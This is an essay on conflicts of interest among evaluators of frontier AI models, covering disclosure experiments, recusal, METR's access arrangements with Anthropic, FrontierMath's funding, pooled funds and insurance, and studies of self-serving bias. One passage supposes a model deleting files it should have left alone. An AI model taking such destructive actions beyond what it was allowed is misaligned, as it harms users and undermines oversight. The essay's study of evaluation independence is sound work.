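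Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two lotteries, one of them clearly better. An adviser who stood to gain from the worse one recommended it. People who heard about the adviser's interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it.

Sah and her colleagues attribute this to the awkwardness of refusing. After the disclosure, turning down the advice could look like an accusation that the adviser was corrupt, rather than just a disagreement about a lottery. Some people also felt that the adviser had in effect asked them for a favor. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from a third party, when people could choose in private and when they could change their minds later.

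A reader who downloads an evaluation report is under no such pressure, because he will probably never meet its authors. The pressure is a greater danger inside a review team or an expert panel. If a respected member opens a meeting by saying she uses the model every day and hopes nobody minds, her colleagues may find it harder to challenge her than if she had said nothing. The group could avoid much of this awkwardness if members made their declarations in writing, someone outside the group circulated them, and members voted privately.

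The interest doesn't have to be financial. Surgeons tend to favor surgery, and some tell their patients so. *Effect of Physician Disclosure of Specialty Bias on Patient Trust and Treatment Choice* (2016), by Sah, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel, found that men choosing between treatments for early prostate cancer were more likely to have surgery if their surgeons mentioned this bias. An experiment suggested that the disclosure had increased their trust. A surgeon's belief in surgery resembles a programmer's belief in her coding agent. In both cases, admitting the bias can make the speaker seem more trustworthy, and the listener may not get a second opinion when he should.

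### Whether expert readers do better

People who read AI evaluations for a living know more about evaluations than the estimators knew about coins, so they might make better use of a disclosure. There are two useful tests of this in medicine.

In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (*BMJ*, 2019), Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues report a randomized trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Only half of the reviewers saw the authors' full disclosure forms before judging a paper. The two groups' average ratings of overall quality differed by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The disclosures made no clear difference even for papers whose authors had conflicts to report.

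The reviewers had the whole manuscript, and if the methods were sound, they may have seen no reason to mark it down because of who paid the authors. Nobody knows what the right ratings would have been, so the trial can't show that the reviewers made a mistake. But it does count against the expectation that experts will automatically adjust their judgment once they have the information.

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists short summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's quality and funding source. The 269 doctors who replied had less confidence in a trial, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, if the summary said that a drug company had funded the trial. They marked down rigorous industry-funded trials about as much as weak ones.

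The two results may differ because the doctors saw a short summary and had little besides the funding to judge by, whereas the reviewers could examine the research itself. Many readers of AI evaluations are closer to the doctors' position, since they see only a summary and some scores, and the company may have removed part of the evidence. If they respond as the doctors did, evaluators who disclose heavy use will lose credibility, however careful they were, and those who don't disclose it won't.

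That gives people a reason to hide their use. Staufer and colleagues point out that even with comprehensive reporting rules, it is still hard to check whether a disclosure is accurate.

Some people may also be unable to disclose everything. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that she signed a "secret general release" with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI. She understands from later legal advice that it is unlikely to be enforceable. But former employees who think such an agreement binds them may leave it out of a public declaration, and readers would then miss one of the more important facts about them.

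### When people avoid conflicts so as to have nothing to declare

Advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse the conflict of interest. In real life people often can, and disclosure works better when they do have that choice.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could choose whether to accept an arrangement that rewarded them for giving biased advice. More advisers turned it down when they had to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure also worked, because advisers who had no conflict could say so. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike being seen as biased.

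Here disclosure works by leading the adviser to avoid the conflict before anyone reads about it. The reader doesn't have to decide how much to discount the advice, and the adviser has no disclosed conflict that could make biased advice feel permissible. Barnes's sale of her OpenAI shares may fit this pattern, although she might have sold them without any disclosure rule.

How well this would work for AI tools depends on how easily evaluators can give them up. Free credits for personal projects are easy to refuse. If every report had to state that "two of the five evaluators have free accounts from the company", an evaluation organization would soon have a reason to pay for those accounts itself. An evaluator could also spread her work over several companies' models, so that she had less to declare about each. Giving up AI altogether would be much harder, and it would be bad if the people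 best at getting results from models stopped using them so that they had nothing to declare.

Sanctions also help. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang, in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), ran an experiment in which people could pay to punish an adviser who misled them. Disclosure combined with this power reduced the bias in the advice. An evaluation organization could similarly have someone repeat a sample of its tests, and stop giving work to evaluators whose errors keep favoring the products they use.

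### Disclosure to someone who can act

Research institutions have long asked their staff to disclose interests to an official before the public hears about them. At the research institute SRI (2023), an ethics officer reviews each researcher's significant financial interests and decides whether any of them conflicts with the research. If so, the officer draws up a plan to manage, reduce or eliminate the conflict, which can include full public disclosure or an independent monitor for the project. MIT (2017) advises its researchers, "When in doubt-disclose." It has a conflict of interest officer for this, and department heads and deans are available for complex cases.

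Both policies concern financial interests, but an oversight body could handle personal use in the same way. Before a review begins, an evaluator would tell an official how much she uses the model, on what terms, and how much slower she would be without it. The official could then:

- let her go ahead, if she uses the model lightly and pays for it herself;
- have someone who relies on a different company's model repeat her most important tests;
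- let her design tests and explain the results but leave the final judgment to others.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology already do something like the last of these. Under their rules, which Bak-Coleman holds up as a model, a panel member with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. The rules also cover ties to companies with competing products, and an AI oversight body could ask about competing products too.

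An official can take any of these steps without estimating how biased the evaluator is. The estimators in the coin experiment failed because they had to turn a vague warning into a number. An official who orders a second set of tests only has to recognize that the first evaluator has a stake, and the second set may show whether that stake affected the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the suitably modest claim that disclosure can make sources of bias "more visible and easier to manage", though they become easier to manage only if someone is responsible for managing them.

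Even then, the official may do nothing. On the FDA committees that Lurie and colleagues studied, disclosure was common but recusal was rare. The White House knew enough about David Sacks's investments to write waivers for them. An official at a small evaluation organization might be reluctant to restrict its best engineer, and might use the same model all day himself. An outside check would help. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and such a body could also inspect how auditors handled the conflicts their staff declared.

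The rules for the EU's scientific panel already provide for both public and internal disclosure. Members publish their declarations, and the AI Act requires the European AI Office to establish procedures to manage and prevent conflicts. How well these measures address members' personal use of AI will depend on whether anyone asks them about that use.

Public disclosure is still worth having, partly because it discourages people from accepting free benefits and partly because some readers can act on it. A government that receives a favorable report from a team of heavy users can commission another, which is what ISED has in mind when it mentions further independent testing. A large customer can run its own trial before buying. Disclosure does much less for a member of the public who reads a single report about a model he can't test. He would learn little from being told that one of five evaluators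 uses the model every day, but more if the report added that a colleague who doesn't use it had repeated her tests and got the same results.

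## The case for changing institutions instead of regulating individuals

Recusal replaces a conflicted person with someone who has no conflict, but if the whole organization depends on a company's cooperation, the replacement works under the same pressure. Having a second evaluator repeat a colleague's tests has a similar limit, because both can use the model only if the company lets them.

People who want to change institutions first care less about an evaluator's AI subscription than about who pays her employer, who gives it access and who chose it for the job. These arrangements can affect every report the organization writes. They are also easier to check than a person's habits, because contracts and donations leave records.

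### Depending on a company for access

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but only the company can let outsiders examine an unreleased model or how its own staff use it. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies usually grant such access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Companies can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

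If an evaluator publishes a harsh report, the company can give it less help without cutting it off entirely. The company can send the next model a week before release instead of a month, answer fewer questions or stop supplying free computing. The evaluator's next report will then contain less, which its donors and job applicants may notice. An evaluator that foresees this has a reason to soften the first report.

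Companies could bias the results by inviting back the more lenient evaluators. The published reports would then be too favorable even if every evaluator were honest and had nothing to declare on a conflict-of-interest form.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models METR evaluated between March 2023 and September 2026. METR partnered with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission. The leading American companies don't release their best models this way.

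METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as meaningful oversight. METR had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something worrying.

The terms have since improved. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions of the six METR employees who moved into its offices in October 2026. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. But METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

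METR's history with Anthropic is evidence against the simple prediction that critics lose access. In May 2026, METR criticized the company's risk report, objecting to the small sample, broad questions and framing of a staff survey used as evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before, and METR then published another critical review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

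This is only one relationship, however, and Anthropic had publicly promised to bring in outside evaluators, so dropping a critic would have embarrassed it. A company that had made no such promise could more easily let a relationship lapse. Nobody can tell what METR would have written if it had never needed to go back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also chose its own evaluators. Besides METR, it named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture had announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Even if an Accenture consultant stopped using Claude, her employer would still have a commercial reason to want it to succeed.

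### METR's money and free tokens

METR has done a lot to keep AI companies' money out of its budget. It accepts no payment for its assessments and no donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. Its listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

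According to Fortune (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love more accountability. He may well be right about their motives, but many of them probably own shares in the companies that AVERI wants audited.

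METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge customers by the number they use. SE Gyges argues that tokens are as good as cash because they are the main thing AI companies sell. He estimates that METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars, though he is sure it never would.

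His comparison with cash is fairer for engineering than for evaluations. If a company charged an evaluator for every test, a thorough inspection would cost more than a superficial one, and the company would earn money from both.

METR could probably afford to pay for its engineers' everyday use of AI. It lists 25 technical staff. If each used $100 of tokens per day for 250 working days, the bill would be $625,000 a year. The $100 is a guess, and large experiments could cost far more, but donors who already pay for 25 salaries might cover the tokens too.

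SE Gyges also questions donations to METR. He traces $10 million of its recent funding to a program at RAND, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that he can't prove it. Money that has passed through two other organizations gives Anthropic's investors little control over a particular report. But the case suggests that it is hard to find large donors to AI safety work who have no connection to an AI company.

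METR's confidentiality policy has six levels, from public to shared only with a small internal group. The policy covers funding and relationships with AI companies as well as unreleased models (METR, 2026). METR needs secrecy to get access to those models, but secrecy about funding and relationships makes it harder for outsiders to judge how independent METR is.

### FrontierMath and its secret funder

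In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project.

OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Its contract had barred Epoch from naming it until about the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was funding the work, and it hadn't named OpenAI. Many contributors learned the details only when people began discussing them online in January 2025.

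Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's funding and access. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them to run its own checks. Epoch also said that in future projects it would aim to tell contributors about funding and access from the start.

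In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, much lower than the score its funder, OpenAI, had announced. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the company had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems.

Rules for individuals would have done little to prevent the original problem. A mathematician with no shares in OpenAI and no interest in chatbots could still have written problems for OpenAI without knowing it. The secrecy came from a contract between two organizations, and only Epoch could have refused to sign it.

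Some companies rank AI models and also sell services to the developers of those models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses Scale AI, which publishes rankings of models and sells training data. Its customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it ranked. In June 2025 Meta, another AI developer, bought 49% of Scale AI.

The researchers simulated two companies with this double role, using GPT-4o as one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two new models' answers to 805 questions. Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model 49% of the time.

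Neither judge had any money at stake. AI judges may not behave like the human experts whom ranking companies employ, but the result suggests that a company could unintentionally favor its customers' models because its staff had taught those models what a good answer looks like. Having different people do the ranking would help only if they had different tastes.

### Governments as customers

Governments oversee AI companies and also buy from them. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced several deals for AI products at almost no charge. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months of Grok.

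These offers were public, and taxpayers got the savings. But a very low price lets thousands of employees get used to a tool before their agency has to decide what it is worth. If an agency with 10,000 users later had to pay $25 a month for each, the annual bill would be $3 million.

An agency that restricted its own supplier could lose its discount, and it might also have to retrain staff, rebuild software that relied on the model and explain why it had approved the product. But when four companies charge next to nothing, switching is easy, and each company has a reason to keep the government happy. The danger is greater once an agency has built its systems around one model.

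Being a customer doesn't always make a government lenient. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on military use. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, which suggests that stopping at once would have been difficult. A federal judge blocked the order the following month while Anthropic challenged it in court. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, so it is weak evidence of how agencies would react if an evaluator found the model unsafe.

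The UK has looser arrangements. It signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both cover the use of the company's AI in public services and cooperation with the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. A minister who hopes OpenAI will help modernize public services may be uncomfortable when the institute criticizes the company's latest model.

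A government can reduce this conflict by keeping the people who buy AI apart from those who test it. In the United States, the General Services Administration handles purchasing deals, while the government's main AI testing center is part of the Commerce Department. The two have separate managers, but both answer to the president. Governments can also strengthen oversight as customers. Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits of the advanced AI they buy, especially for sensitive areas such as health and defense.

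### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

The simplest reform is to agree on an evaluator's fee in advance and pay it regardless of what she finds. This removes the reward for a favorable result, but she may still want the next contract. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Its audit fee did not formally depend on approving the accounts, but it had a great deal to lose by upsetting Enron.

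*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, who would move to a different company after a set period. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of what each company invests in developing general-purpose AI, which comes to about $10 million on an investment of $19 billion, or $50 million on $100 billion.

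This would remove the direct financial link, but a company that disliked the results could stop contributing unless a law required it to pay. The fund also couldn't make a company hand over a model. Koivula and Tlaie recognize that evaluators need enough access. They want evaluators to have a protected way to report interference, and they want companies that retaliate to be penalized. A voluntary fund would struggle to enforce such penalties. Rotation also has a drawback, since each new team would have to learn how the company works.

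A public body could assign the evaluators instead. The best evidence for this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

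Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they were more truthful when someone other than the plant chose and paid them, which strongly supports the institutional view.

The economists changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. The auditors' work was also fairly easy to check, because a second engineer could measure the same chimney against the same legal limit. AI evaluations are harder to check because two good evaluators can disagree about what to measure. A public body that assigned evaluators would need enough expertise to know which ones were competent, and it might be reluctant to send a strict one to a company whose products the government uses.

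Several American proposals leave the choice with the company. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot program with up to five such organizations, whose approval could help a company defend itself in court.

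Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their standards faster. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that has written model legislation for this approach, says it thinks participation should be compulsory where a catastrophe is possible and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several, but says competition fits the voluntary part better. That distinction is sensible because a company that must have a certificate will be tempted to look for the verifier most likely to give it one.

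*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, objects that these verifiers would depend on the developers who select and pay them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that charged too little to cover a dangerous model would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to judge the risk correctly.

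Insurers may not be able to judge AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. A compulsory insurance scheme could require AI developers to open their records, but insurers would still need evaluators to interpret them.

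Insurance also works less well for the largest risks. An insurer with $10 billion in assets loses $10 billion whether an accident costs that much or a hundred times more, so it has little reason to care about the difference. Koivula and Tlaie, who favor insurance as a long-term incentive, acknowledge that worldwide risks from AI are much harder to insure than car accidents.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would work alongside any of these systems. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The board inspects accounting firms and can punish them for bad work. The government would give final approval to the AI version's standards.

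In 2023 the accounting board's staff found at least one serious deficiency in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. But companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the board polices that conflict of interest without removing it. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

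The board has had conflicts of its own. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over misconduct that included using confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It got some of this information through former board employees it had hired.

### The stakes that remain

Critics of the institutional approach can point out that an evaluator assigned by a public body and paid from a pooled fund may still spend eleven hours a day using Claude Code. The reforms would protect her employer from retaliation by Anthropic, but they wouldn't reduce the work she would lose if Anthropic had to withdraw the model.

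The Gujarat auditors probably had little personal attachment to the factories they inspected. They wanted to be paid and hired again, so changing who paid and hired them changed their incentives. Changing who pays an AI evaluator would not remove her wish to keep a favorite tool. Random assignment could make things worse by sending a heavy Claude user to review Claude, unless the public body first asked her which models she relied on.

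Insurance is a partial exception. If an underwriter was too lenient with a model because she liked using it, her employer could lose money, so her manager would have a reason to check her work. A nonprofit evaluator doesn't face the same direct loss when a model it has cleared causes harm.

Institutional reform also takes longer than regulating individuals. A legal duty to pay into a fund would require legislation, and insurers would need time to learn how to price the risk. By contrast, an evaluation organization could ask its staff about their AI use this week.

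## How personal stakes distort judgment

Asking evaluators about their AI use is worthwhile only if depending on a product changes how an honest person judges it. People who want to be fair, and believe they are being fair, still tend to favor the conclusion that suits them. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, and most of the evidence for it comes from lawsuits, audits and medicine.

### The motorcycle accident

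Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment for *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They condensed a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000, into 27 pages of testimony and other evidence. Students worked in pairs, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they were reading the same pages.

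Each student read the same file, privately guessed how much a Texas judge had awarded, and earned an extra dollar if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560. Each pair then had half an hour to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar, the driver started with $10, and delay cost each side up to $2.50 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied, leaving the driver with $4.44 and the motorcyclist with 56 cents. Settling immediately for the same amount would have left them with $6.94 and $3.06.

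The students had good reasons to guess accurately and to settle quickly. The researchers told some pairs their roles before they read the file, and the others only after they had read it and made their guesses.

| When the students learned their roles | Average gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading and guessing | $6,936 | 6% |

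The smaller gap could easily be due to chance, since those students guessed without knowing which side they would be on.

The order matters because all the pairs had the same information, roles and money at stake by the time they negotiated. If greed or bluffing had caused the failures, both groups should have failed about equally often. But only the first group already had a side to favor when it read the file. In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the economist David Autor (2006) explains the design by saying that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

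An evaluator who relies on a model is like the students who learned their roles first, because she knows which result she would prefer before she reads the evidence. Even if she tries to set that preference aside when she writes her conclusion, it may already have affected how she weighed the evidence.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a later experiment with the same file, in which 49 pairs of business students learned their roles at the start. The researchers asked 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 with the list and $21,783 without it. This suggests that people can weigh unwelcome evidence fairly if something makes them look at it.

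The size of the original effect is doubtful. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication a success, partly because the way students weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect of knowing their roles. That verdict is generous, since their results support the explanation better than the original effect size.

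Real negotiators show a similar pattern. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides listed nearby districts they considered comparable. The districts on the unions' lists paid teachers about $700 a year more, on average, than those on the boards' lists, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. The negotiators may have chosen their lists tactically, so this is weaker evidence of honest bias. But AI evaluators also have to choose comparisons, for example when they decide which older model to use as the limit on how dangerous a new one should be.

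### Taking a side with nothing to gain

The students in the motorcycle case earned more if their side did well. Other experiments have removed that reward and still found bias.

Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as a justice in mock Supreme Court arguments about insider trading. Most had no more than 30 minutes to read the materials and ten minutes to argue. Afterwards, more than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The share among the justices was in between.

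Spamann also reminded some students that they should now answer as neutral observers. The two sides' predictions differed by 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and by 31 points among other students who had received their roles in class. This 5-point difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) asked 149 students in Germany to imagine working as an intern for the prosecution or the defense in a theft case. The students spent 20 minutes outlining an argument for their side, then predicted how real judges had decided the case. They earned €5 for a correct prediction, and nothing else they did affected their pay. The prosecution's interns were still 14 percentage points more likely than the defense's to predict a conviction.

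Before the students saw the case, the researchers asked them to rate similar clues in harmless settings, such as how far to trust a bystander who was 95% sure of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. The students rated the clues again after the case. Their ratings had moved toward the side they had represented, mainly because they now gave less weight to evidence against it.

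An AI evaluator's personal stake in a model could distort her judgment without any dishonesty. If a model she relies on deletes files it should have left alone, she may decide that the instructions were ambiguous. She might call the same behavior reckless in a model she never uses.

These results are hard to attribute to personal stakes. Spamann's students had nothing to gain from either side, so he prefers the term "role-induced bias". Nobody tells an AI user to argue for a product, and someone who quietly uses one may never take on anything like a lawyer's role. But some heavy users do, by persuading colleagues to adopt a tool, defending it in arguments and writing enthusiastic posts about it. An oversight body that asks only about hours of use would miss this advocacy.

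Bias from a role may also wear off. Engel and Glöckner cite research in which people's altered view of the evidence later returned to normal. This finding lends some support to cooling-off periods, at least for people who change jobs.

### Auditors and company appraisers

Professionals might resist these pressures better than students. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* by giving 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five difficult, hypothetical cases. Half read that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers.

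Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for an investor, a statistically significant difference. When the auditors calculated the correct figures themselves, those working for the company again gave more favorable answers, but that difference was not significant. The evidence for bias among professionals is therefore mixed even within this experiment.

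Still, an eight-point difference is striking because the clients were hypothetical and paid no fees, so the auditors had little reason to favor anyone. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Moore and colleagues then tested whether paying people for accuracy would remove the bias. They recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. All four read the same report on a company that the buyer might purchase. The agents first advised their clients, then gave the researchers a valuation that the clients would never see. An agent earned $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the figure chosen by a panel of eight accounting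 and finance professors.

Although the agents were paid for accuracy, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents could double their bonus by betting that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but those who took the bet were no more accurate than those who declined it.

The researchers varied how the agents earned money for advising clients. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more when their client did, and some depended on a reward the client could give or withhold afterwards. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with only 56 agents divided among six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

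In a final experiment, every agent received the fixed fee. The sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million compared with $11.3 million). Agents who spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were not clearly more biased than the others.

The agents may just have been staying consistent with the public position they had already taken. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but think professionals would feel the same pressure even more strongly. They also acknowledge that, unlike real auditors, their participants faced no punishment for a dishonest report. The $3 bonus in the study was a much weaker incentive than the threat of losing a license.

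### Doctors and free lunches

Laboratory experiments can show that bias exists, but not whether small benefits affect people in their normal work. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, because American drug companies have to report what they give doctors, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, records what the doctors prescribe.

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) combined these records for 279,669 doctors and four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted just one meal prescribed the promoted drug more often than those who had accepted none. The odds ratios below come from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*. The last column illustrates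 them by assuming that doctors without a meal choose the drug for 10% of suitable patients.

| Promoted drug | Used for | Odds of prescribing it after one meal, relative to no meal | Share of patients, if 10% without a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 1.18 | 11.6% |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.52 | 14.4% |
| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 1.70 | 15.9% |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 2.18 | 19.5% |

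Doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed the drugs at higher rates still.

The study was too large for chance to be a serious explanation, but it can't show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives may invite doctors who already like a drug, and those doctors may be more willing to come. The payment records covered only the last five months of 2013, while the prescription records covered the whole year, so doctors wrote some of the prescriptions before the meals. The meals also usually come with a sales talk, which may influence doctors more than the food does.

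In *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (2021), Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of drug company payments to physicians. Thirty studies found that payments were associated with more prescribing in every analysis they ran, and the other six found this in some analyses but not others. In 25 of the studies, prescribing rose with the number or size of the payments.

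*Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021), by Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller, came closer to isolating the effect of payments by following the same doctors over time. Before a payment, the recipients' prescribing followed the same trend as other doctors'. In the months just after it, they prescribed more of the paying company's drug. This is hard to explain if companies simply pay doctors who already favor their drugs. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, a later study in the *BMJ*, considers the evidence from several studies of this kind strong enough to suggest that payments do affect prescribing.

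### Lisa Rosenbaum's objections

A doctor who changes her prescribing after a free lunch from a drug company hasn't necessarily harmed anyone. Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, emphasized this in three essays there in May 2015. She argued that suspicion of the drug industry came more from moral outrage over a few scandals than from evidence that ties to companies hurt patients. A doctor might learn about a good drug from a company and treat people better as a result. Rosenbaum also thought that critics focused too much on money relative to other sources of bias, such as ambition or attachment to a theory, and that they ignored the harm strict rules did when they discouraged useful collaboration or kept experts from sharing what they knew.

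Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, all former editors at the journal, replied in the *BMJ* with *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals: a very bad idea* (2015). They pointed out that society expects judges to step aside from cases in which they have money at stake, and journalists not to write about companies they have invested in. Nobody considers this an insult to either profession, and the three saw no reason to treat doctors differently. A year later, in a commentary that Cox quotes in *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain Brand-name Drugs*, Steinbrook argued that patients would be better off if manufacturers stopped paying for meals and spent more on independent research.

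Rosenbaum was right about a gap in the evidence. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review of research up to July 2016, covers 19 studies. Fifteen consistently linked contact with companies to more or worse prescribing, but none measured what happened to patients. Carey and her colleagues found that doctors prescribed slightly less effective drugs after a payment, but the difference was probably too small to matter medically.

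There is also little sign of the benefits Rosenbaum hoped for. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) found no evidence that information from drug companies improved prescribing overall, but could not rule out that it sometimes did.

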